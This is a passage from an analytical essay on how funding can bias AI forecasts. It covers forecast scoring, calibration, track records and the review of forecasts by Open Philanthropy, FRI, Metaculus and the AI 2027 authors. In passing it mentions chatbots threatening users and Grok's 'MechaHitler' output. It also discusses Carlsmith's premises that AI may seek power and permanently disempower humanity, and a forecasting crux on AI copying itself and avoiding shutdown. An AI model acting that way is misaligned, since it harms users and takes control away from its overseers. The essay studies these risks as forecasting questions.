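Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the 65% projection for the slower growth they expect in computing power and research staff, which moved the earliest start to mid-2028. Kokotajlo's own median date for full coding automation is 2029, and Lifland's is the early 2030s.

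They could have made their scenario look more accurate by leading with the 84% figure, but they didn't, which is mild evidence of good faith. It would have been better to choose the averaging method in April 2025, because then nobody would have to judge their motives.

They had even more discretion in comparing METR's time horizons with their forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. The first comparison is a better test of the model, while the second tests the forecast that most readers saw. A forecaster who had registered that graph would have to be scored against it.

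The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research has a subtler problem, because the estimate of the starting point changed after the forecast was made. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its first coding trial. The group later told a reader that the trial had convinced them they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

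As a hypothetical example, suppose the authors estimated the speed-up at 10% in early 2025 and forecast 20% by the end of the year, but later decided that it was really 2% at the start and 10% at the end. The grade would be zero if progress were measured from the original 10%, but 80% of the predicted pace if it were measured from the revised 2%, since the speed-up would have risen 8 points against a forecast rise of 10. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders confirmed that the low score for this item mostly reflected their change of mind about the level of the speed-up and admitted that they hadn't been sure how best to handle it.

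Their verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is harder to check. The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, in which chatbots abused or threatened users unprompted. In 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a potential counterexample but did not decide whether it counted, because users had partly provoked it. One reader objected that "frequently updated" models could mean almost anything and gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

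*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The grader acknowledges that the grade for one claim depends on how broadly one reads it. Aschenbrenner was right on the narrow reading, that the very best models would stay proprietary. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on it, and invited readers to disagree. An outside grader would have faced the same choice between readings.

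### A funder that scores its own staff

Open Philanthropy has recorded forecasts about its own grants, though mostly grants unrelated to AI. Its staff can add predictions to a grant's write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. When the predictions fall due, Open Philanthropy's staff mark them true or false.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. Staff had marked only 743 of those as true or false. Another 487 were overdue, and 115 had been set aside as "not assessed", for example because the wording was too vague. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 staff would have got by answering 50% every time.

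The missing results could easily eliminate that advantage. If the 487 overdue predictions averaged a score of 0.30, the combined score would be 0.25. Many were awaiting a decision on renewing the grant, so they may well differ from those staff had already scored.

Prieto also acknowledged that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, because that person was in contact with the recipient and knew what had happened. A prediction made at 70% scores 0.09 if it is true and 0.49 if it is false. If staff had given themselves the benefit of the doubt and marked 37 such predictions, 5% of the total, as true when they were false, the correct average would be about 0.237, and more than half of the advantage would disappear. Nobody has shown that they did this. Open Philanthropy could easily check by asking a colleague who doesn't know the probabilities to rescore a random sample of the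 predictions.

Even an impartial scorer could not have scored some of the predictions reliably. One gave an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant, a decision the forecaster could influence. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the recipient's work "very good".

### What the funder can still influence

If the hypothetical institute registers its forecast of October 2028 on a public platform, it can't change the date to 2027 after hearing about a new training run, or quietly delete the forecast if 2028 passes without the predicted event. If it also registers a plan that includes the version with power shortages, readers will be able to tell if it leaves that version out. These would be the riskiest methods anyway for a foundation that wanted to shape the forecast, since they involve changing or hiding something that exists.

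The safer ways for a funder to slant a forecast, such as choosing the institute, the question or the data, all come before the forecast is recorded. Recording a slanted forecast doesn't correct it, and events may take years to expose it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for instance, used 38 questions to score, in mid-2025, forecasts made in 2022.

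People can quote selectively even from a perfect record. The Metaculus community's date for the question now called "weakly general AI" was around 2050 in early 2020. It later fell to October 2042 and, about a year after that, to January 2026, the date reported in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By October 2025 the date was October 2027, and in July 2026 Metaculus listed it as August 2028. Each of these is a genuine, dated forecast, so a foundation that wanted to sound alarmed could have quoted January 2026 and linked to the source. Readers who saw only "human-like AI" in the headline would not have learned that the question's criteria involve the Loebner Prize and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

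## How much bias a scored track record can reveal

Anyone can score a recorded forecast once it has resolved. Scoring works against funder bias by giving forecasters a reason to state what they believe, and over many questions it may also show that their forecasts lean in one direction. Simple calculations show how large a bias can remain despite both effects.

### The price of shading a forecast

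The Brier score for a yes/no question is

(*q* − *x*)²

where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is, so she can't change it. The second term is the expected penalty for stating something other than her belief. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If she believes 60% and states 70%, her expected score rises by 0.1², from 0.24 to 0.25.

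The penalty grows with the square of the shift, so small shifts add very little to it. Overstating by 20 points adds 400 times as much as overstating by one point.

Now suppose that she gains *b* dollars from a funder for each unit of upward shift, and loses *k* dollars for each unit of Brier score. (One unit of shift is the whole distance from 0% to 100%.) The gain might be a better chance of another grant, and the loss might be a smaller prize or a worse reputation. A shift of *s* changes her expected income by

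*bs* − *ks*²

which is largest when *s* = *b*/(2*k*). If *b* is $1,000, or $10 per percentage point, and *k* is $5,000, the best shift is 10 points. She gains $100 from the funder and loses $50 through her score. Making *k* ten times larger reduces the best shift to one point. Scoring therefore shrinks the bias but never removes it completely.

Some funders may care more about a headline than about each extra percentage point. If a forecaster believes an event has a 45% chance but states 51%, the institute can announce that the event is "more likely than not". With *k* at $5,000, the forecaster's expected penalty for the misstatement is only $18.

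These penalties apply only if someone scores the question. If the chance of that is one half, the expected penalty halves and the best shift doubles to 20 points. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, participants answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 questions (22%) that had resolved by 2025. With a 22% chance of being scored and the same payments as before, a forecaster would do best by adding 45 points. For a question that will never resolve, *k* is zero and she would do best by stating 100%.

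### How many questions it takes to see a lean

The simplest test for bias compares a forecaster's average stated probability with the share of events that happened. If the forecasts averaged 60% and half the events happened, they were 10 points too high on average, but luck can also produce a gap that size.

For a yes/no event at even odds, the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lean of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs *d* to be 2.8 standard errors. That requires

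*n* = 2.8² × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 1.96/*d*²

| Size of the lean | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 |
| 10 points | 196 |
| 5 points | 784 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

The tester needs fewer questions when the odds are lopsided. If the true chance of each event is 10%, about 71 questions are enough to detect a 10-point lean. But most sets of AI forecasts are small. With 38 questions at even odds, the tester could reliably detect only a lean of 23 points or more.

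### When every outcome depends on the pace of AI

The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of AI questions. If progress is faster than expected, several benchmark scores and several companies' revenues will probably all come in high. When the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 196 questions are worth 9.6 independent ones, and 10,000 questions are worth 9.99. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10. Ten independent questions would reliably expose a lean of about 44 points, so a tester could collect questions about the same few years forever without being able to detect a lean of 10.

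Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with coins that has almost the same correlation, 1/9. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the later coins land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Applied to AI, the hidden coin could be whether progress is fast or slow, and heads could be "yes" on a question about a milestone. The table gives the expected Brier score of three forecasters who each state the same probability every time. (Paleka and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which ranks the three in the same order.)

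| Stated probability | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The forecaster who states 1/2 is the honest one, since nobody knows how the hidden coin landed. She has the best score on average, but with enough questions she almost never comes first. Suppose a foundation pays the forecaster who always states 2/3 because it likes forecasts of fast progress. That forecaster has an even chance of having the best track record of the three, and if so, nobody could tell from the record alone that the forecaster had been lucky.

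Prizes can make this worse. A contest that rewards only the top scorers gives people a reason to forecast as if one version of the future were certain, even if the scoring rule is proper. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

They propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date. This would help, but slowly, because detecting a 10-point lean takes about 20 periods if each provides at most as much information as ten independent questions. With one-year periods, that means two decades of forecasts from the same team, and the pace of AI progress in one year probably isn't independent of the pace in the next.

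### What the AI track records contain

Open Philanthropy commissioned one of the larger sets of scored AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 and offered prize money for accuracy. The tournament had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Prieto worked for the funder but published the data and code with the results, and later thanked an outsider for finding errors in them.

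The answer to each question was a number, such as the best score on a benchmark, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible values. Prieto checked where the true value fell in the crowd's distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the true value should land above the median about half the time and be equally likely to land in any tenth of the distribution. The results across all 69 questions were consistent with that.

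The overall result hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but chance could explain the difference.

The finding on computing power has little to do with training compute. Some of those questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers. People mostly use these machines for scientific simulations, and some near the top of the list lack the graphics chips AI developers rely on. Similarly, the number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

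The forecasts were poor, averaging 0.70 on Metaculus's logarithmic score, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. When forecasts were too high, they were usually far too high. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles, although for a well-calibrated crowd it would fall between them four times as often as below the 10th.

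The lack of an overall lean doesn't rule out a large shift if the outcomes are correlated. Numerical questions contain more information than yes/no questions, so if the 69 outcomes were independent, a simple test of the average would reliably detect a shift of about 10 percentile points. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, the test would reliably detect only shifts of about 27 points or more.

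Another set of forecasts, from 2021, missed by much more. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at UC Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. Its forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the actual figure was about 50%. They also expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and the best model answered just over two-thirds of the questions correctly. They overestimated progress only on the benchmark that measured how well models resist images altered to fool them.

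Open Philanthropy funded this project too, but it paid Hypermind directly. Someone who later searched Open Philanthropy's AI grants for Steinhardt's name or university found nothing and had to be told about the funding. Steinhardt wondered afterwards whether these forecasters were weak on AI or hadn't tried hard enough. But the results also surprised the specialist AI forecasters he had consulted.

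FRI's XPT had 169 participants. Some were experts on the various threats, and the others were superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of the four main AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
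| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The average individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend.

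Experts have so far continued to underestimate benchmark progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the best score that any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

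That is an embarrassing miss, but the score is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. A commenter noted that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 solved just two more than they had together. FRI will count the 33% even if models do worse on later sets of problems, so luck on one small set can raise the final answer but not lower it.

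In its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

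Forecasts for distant dates can show signs of bias before they resolve. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now, so honest revisions should be unpredictable. If her revisions keep going in the same direction, she probably started too far in the other. LEAP's experts have twice rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Their average rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups had read much the same news between the two surveys, so these revisions are closer to one observation than to hundreds. Several more rises in a row would be more informative.

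### Whether the errors suit the funder

Open Philanthropy paid for the Metaculus tournament and Steinhardt's forecasts, and has also funded FRI. Nearly all the forecasts of AI capabilities from these three sources predicted slower progress than occurred, though Open Philanthropy might be expected to prefer forecasts of fast progress.

This is reasonable evidence that the money did not push forecasters strongly towards predicting fast progress. It is weaker than evidence from four independent records would be, because all four cover years in which language models improved unexpectedly quickly. Since their outcomes are correlated, the records may reflect little more than one surprise shared by several groups of forecasters.

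The direction of an error also can't show what the forecaster would have said without the funder. Suppose a panel would have given an event a 20% chance without funding, the funder's influence raised this to 30%, and events of this kind happen 60% of the time. The panel's record will show forecasts 30 points too low. Outsiders will conclude that the panel is too cautious about AI, although the funder raised its forecasts by 10 points.

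The choice of questions also affects the direction of the apparent bias. Someone who looked only at the benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament would conclude that forecasters underestimate AI, but the questions on computing power and research papers point the other way. A funder can therefore influence which way a track record leans without influencing any forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the group that ran the survey it analyses, describes the survey as helping to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. That is sensible to track, but a sceptic about AI would probably have written different questions.

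Underestimates may even help a funder that worries about AI risk. Once the outcomes are known, the funder can say that AI keeps improving faster than experts expect and that governments should therefore prepare early. The argument has some force, but using it to defend the funder's neutrality would be circular, since the funder would then gain from errors in either direction.

The forecasters' own views explain the errors better than the identity of the funder does. AI 2027, whose writers believed in short timelines, predicted faster progress in 2025 than developers achieved. The forecaster from Planned Obsolescence also expected too much progress on benchmarks. General forecasters and broad panels of experts mostly expected too little. If that pattern holds, a funder can get a forecast it likes by choosing whom to pay, even if the forecasters are entirely honest.

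### How an ignorant forecaster can look calibrated

Forecasters often advertise their calibration, and large crowds do well by this standard. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts, found that events happened about as often as the market prices implied. But results varied by subject, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. As in the Metaculus tournament, good calibration over a large pool of questions can hide bias on the few that matter to a particular funder.

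Calibration also doesn't require knowledge. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one of her 100 forecasts comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. She looks badly calibrated because 20% of her favourites win, not 10%, but her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

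Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a much stronger result in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). A forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, using only her past forecasts, the outcomes and random numbers.

In a simplified version of the method, she states only multiples of 10% and tracks how often events happened after each one. If one of these values is exactly right so far, she uses it again. Events can't have happened too rarely after she said 0%, or too often after 100%. So if none of the values is exactly right, there must be two neighbouring ones, say 40% and 50%, where events have happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. She picks between these two at random.

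If the event happens, her record improves at 50% but worsens at 40%. If it doesn't, the effects are reversed. She can weight her random choice between the two by the size of their errors, so that the expected improvement and the expected damage cancel whether or not the event happens. Her total errors then grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts. After thousands of questions, how often the events happen matches her stated probabilities to within roughly the gap between neighbouring values.

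These forecasts are not useful for making decisions, because they contain no information about the next event. A Brier score would usually reveal this problem, because it also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. But a Brier score is hard to interpret alone, since an average of 0.25 might come from someone who knows nothing, or from the best forecaster in the world answering questions that really are equally likely to resolve either way.

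A good record on short-run questions may also reveal little about the forecasts that funders care about most. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with each of their estimates of long-run risks from AI and other threats. A funder could therefore choose among equally accurate forecasters and still get almost any estimate of these risks by 2100.

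### Comparing rival forecasters

Scores are easier to interpret when two forecasters answer the same questions. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that comparing forecasters can stop an ignorant one from gaming the test. Their test picks whichever forecaster gave the higher probability to the whole sequence of events that occurred. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the other has no strategy that reliably wins, and can avoid losing only by making forecasts very close to the informed forecaster's.

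Suppose one forecaster says 70% on each of 40 questions, another says 50%, and 28 of the events happen. The first forecaster gave that sequence of outcomes about 27 times the probability that the second did. A tester can calculate this ratio without knowing how hard the questions were.

The XPT results show how much such a ratio depends on whether the questions are independent. Multiplying the probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives a ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts over the superforecasters. If the four outcomes reflected a single surprise about the pace of AI, the ratio would be only between two and four. Picking those four questions because their outcomes were surprising also favours the experts, who were no more accurate than the superforecasters over the full set of 38.

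Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee also requires that one forecaster be well informed. In the example with the hidden coin, nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, and the test would pick whoever guessed correctly. This is a danger for FRI's plan to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters on questions like the programming test and then see what they believe about other topics. After a year of unexpectedly fast progress, the top of the ranking will contain many people who always expect fast progress, whether or not they have special skill.

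Even a well-designed comparison of forecasters can reveal a large difference in skill within months, but not a small one. Metaculus runs regular contests between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that in the spring 2026 round, the professionals answered a third of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided *p*-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either side could really have been ahead by about six. The same kind of contest clearly detected the professionals' lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

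Comparing rival forecasts can expose funder bias only if the rivals have different funders. Open Philanthropy funded both the experts and the superforecasters in several of these projects, so comparing the two groups would not reveal a lean they shared. An institute paid by an AI developer, another paid by a foundation and a third with neither kind of funding could register forecasts on the same questions. Readers could then see any differences before the questions resolved, but they would not know whether the funding had changed the forecasters' minds or had gone to people who already held those views.

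An experiment could separate these explanations for a survey panel. The organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of the experts who the funder is before they answer, and tell the other half afterwards. The answers Murphy and colleagues' experts gave to the question about the Millennium Prize Problems suggest a standard deviation of about 38 points. With 339 experts split evenly, the experiment would reliably detect an effect of about 12 points on that question, without waiting until 2040 for the outcome. It would measure only the effect of knowing the funder's name on people's answers, since the same funder would still have approved the panel and the questions.

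## Who reviews a forecast, and who picks the reviewer

Nobody can score a forecast about 2070 for more than 40 years. Until then, readers have to rely on reviewers who examine its reasoning, and the funder often chooses and pays those reviewers.

### Four conditions for an adversarial review

A reviewer is most likely to report a serious fault if she loses nothing by doing so. Much therefore depends on who selects and pays her, since a reviewer who hopes for a grant from the same funder may soften her criticism without being asked. She also needs access to the data, the code and preferably the versions of the forecast that the authors dropped. Readers should get her review unedited, because authors who summarise their critics can leave out the most damaging points. The authors should have to reply in writing, since otherwise they can ignore the criticism until readers lose interest.

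None of the usual forms of review meets all four conditions.

| Form of review | Who selects and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Do readers see the review? | Must the authors answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal review | An editor selects; usually nobody pays | The manuscript, sometimes the data | Usually not | Yes, if they want the paper published |
| Commissioned public review | The funder or a reviewing body | The draft and whatever the authors share | Yes, if the reviewer agrees | No |
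| Prize | Critics volunteer; the sponsor pays the winners it picks | Public material | Usually | No |
| Bounty | Critics volunteer; the authors decide what earns a payment | Public material | If the critic publishes it | They must at least rule on each claim |
| Adversarial collaboration | The organisers select both sides; a funder pays | The other side's arguments and the shared data | Usually as a joint report | Yes, throughout |
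| Unsolicited critique | Critics select themselves, usually unpaid | Public material | Yes | No |

After titotal found errors in the AI 2027 code, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the team should have submitted its work to a journal. Reviewers might have caught some of the errors before hundreds of thousands of people visited the website. But journal reviewers rarely rerun an author's code, and the process is slow. FRI published its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in July 2023, and the journal version came out in 2025. Most journals also keep their reviews secret, so readers can't see which objections the authors didn't answer.

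The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of social science, avoids the secrecy by publishing the reviewers' reports and ratings along with any response from the authors (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025, in *Public Research Evaluation*). It never accepts or rejects a paper. For a paper on AI and economic growth, it named its reviewers, Philip Trammell and Seth Benzell, and published the authors' reply.

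Without the threat of rejection, authors can ignore the reviews, and many do. *Just Ask the Model* tracks 57 of The Unjournal's evaluations. Authors wrote formal responses to 16 of them and clearly made substantive revisions after at least five. In another seven cases, they said they intended to revise.

The Unjournal's reviewers also examined FRI's tournament and asked whether showing participants their earlier forecasts had anchored them to those numbers. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that people find it harder to change their minds after committing in public. The Unjournal had Anthropic's Claude compare the two versions, and Claude gave a 35–50% chance that the reviewers had prompted this addition. The journal's own reviewers could also have asked for it. FRI did not act on several larger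 requests, including one for more statistical tests.

Unsolicited critics can be just as open, as Jonas Moss was when he debated METR's time horizons in public with Thomas Kwa.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of a report by one of its own employees, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

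0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith made this 5% estimate public in April 2021. That December he published ten reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), and he later added two more. Some of the documents include his replies. In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, also with Open Philanthropy's money.

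The 12 reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Their median was about 3%, and seven were below Carlsmith's 5%. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027. The last column gives the superforecasters' medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
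|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that plans and understands strategy becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look useful | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
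| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **0.00002%** | **65%** | **1%** |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agreed on when such AI will be possible and whether losing power to it would be a catastrophe. Nearly all of their disagreement came from two premises: how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely humanity is to lose power permanently. Reviewers who give only an overall verdict can't show readers where they differ in this way.

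Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. He and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that splitting an argument into many steps tends to make the overall probability too low. People may give each step a cautious probability without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and small differences compound. Six steps at 80% give 26% overall, while six at 90% give 53%. Good Judgment added a question about this problem to its survey.

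The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Multiplying a group's typical answers can give a misleading total, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next. Suppose there are six steps, and half a group gives 90% for each while the other half gives 10%. The average answer at each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 1.6%. But if each person's answers are multiplied first, the resulting totals average about 27%.

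By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, even though seven of the ten reviewers published by then had given less than 5%. He gave no reason in his note on the change. The more pessimistic reviewers may have persuaded him, or news about AI may have. He said his 2024 revision of the report fixed a typo and a link, and added links to the reviews and to a shorter version.

He did not move far towards the superforecasters' 1% either. He wrote that their arguments hadn't changed his mind much, that he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, and that he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The XPT gives some support to his doubt about long-term questions, since accuracy on its resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Still, the report was written inside the organisation that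 paid for the reviews, and neither set of reviews clearly changed its conclusion.

### A contest to change the funder's mind

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to challenge its views on AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could address the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, or the chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe. The announcement defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than human workers would cost.

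An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays. Before the contest, the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's mark depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts involved.

Thorstad objected that a foundation would normally put no more than one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the other places with leading scientists and other specialists. Jason Schukraft replied for Open Philanthropy that outside judges would find it harder to represent the views that the essays were meant to change. That is a good answer if the aim is to improve Open Philanthropy's decisions, but outsiders can't learn much about which arguments are right from prizes judged this way.

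Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that if investors expected AI to make people much richer or kill them within 30 years, people would save less now and interest rates would be higher. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence that AI will make a sudden, uncontrollable leap in ability. The second and third prizes also went to essays on AI risk, including one that put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default at under 1%.

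Open Philanthropy did not fund the XPT, but it gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its AI worldview. Nine months before the prize, it had recommended a separate $6.3 million over three years for FRI's future research.

Spending $300,000 on this contest suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted more than agreement. It is less clear whether the essays changed anyone's mind. Schukraft told a reader that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as moving the judges' views "a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a panellist's mind and how, but nobody from Open Philanthropy answered in that discussion. The panel had published its starting estimates, but the announcement of the winners doesn't give the judges' final ones. If each judge had recorded an estimate before and after reading each finalist, outsiders could have seen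 which essays made a difference, with almost no extra work for the judges.

The judges may have been right not to change their views much, because readers found serious faults in the winning essays. Matthew Barnett pointed out that people who expect AI to lengthen their lives or raise returns on investment might save more, which would lower interest rates. Another winner, Alex Bates, combined many forecasters' estimates for a series of steps. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, commented that the core problem was treating the estimates at each step as independent. In the example of the group split between 90% and 10%, this mistake would lower the result from 27% to 1.6%.

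Schukraft noted that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Without their comments on each essay, a reader can't tell which arguments the judges found convincing.

### Two camps that argued for eight weeks

Open Philanthropy also recommended $150,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI risk. The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

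| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
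| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the sceptics' arguments were not the only cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. They also largely agreed about whether very capable AI will arrive this century. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

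One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI has dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A crux generally narrows the gap between two sides on average only if they also disagree about how likely it is, because the result will then surprise one side more than the other.

As an invented example, suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of METR's finding such capabilities at 60%. She would move to 31% if METR found them and to 16% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the finding at 20%, and would move to 0.3% or 0.05%. If the true chance of the finding is 40%, the expected gap in percentage points is

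0.40 × (31 − 0.3) + 0.60 × (16 − 0.05) ≈ 21.9

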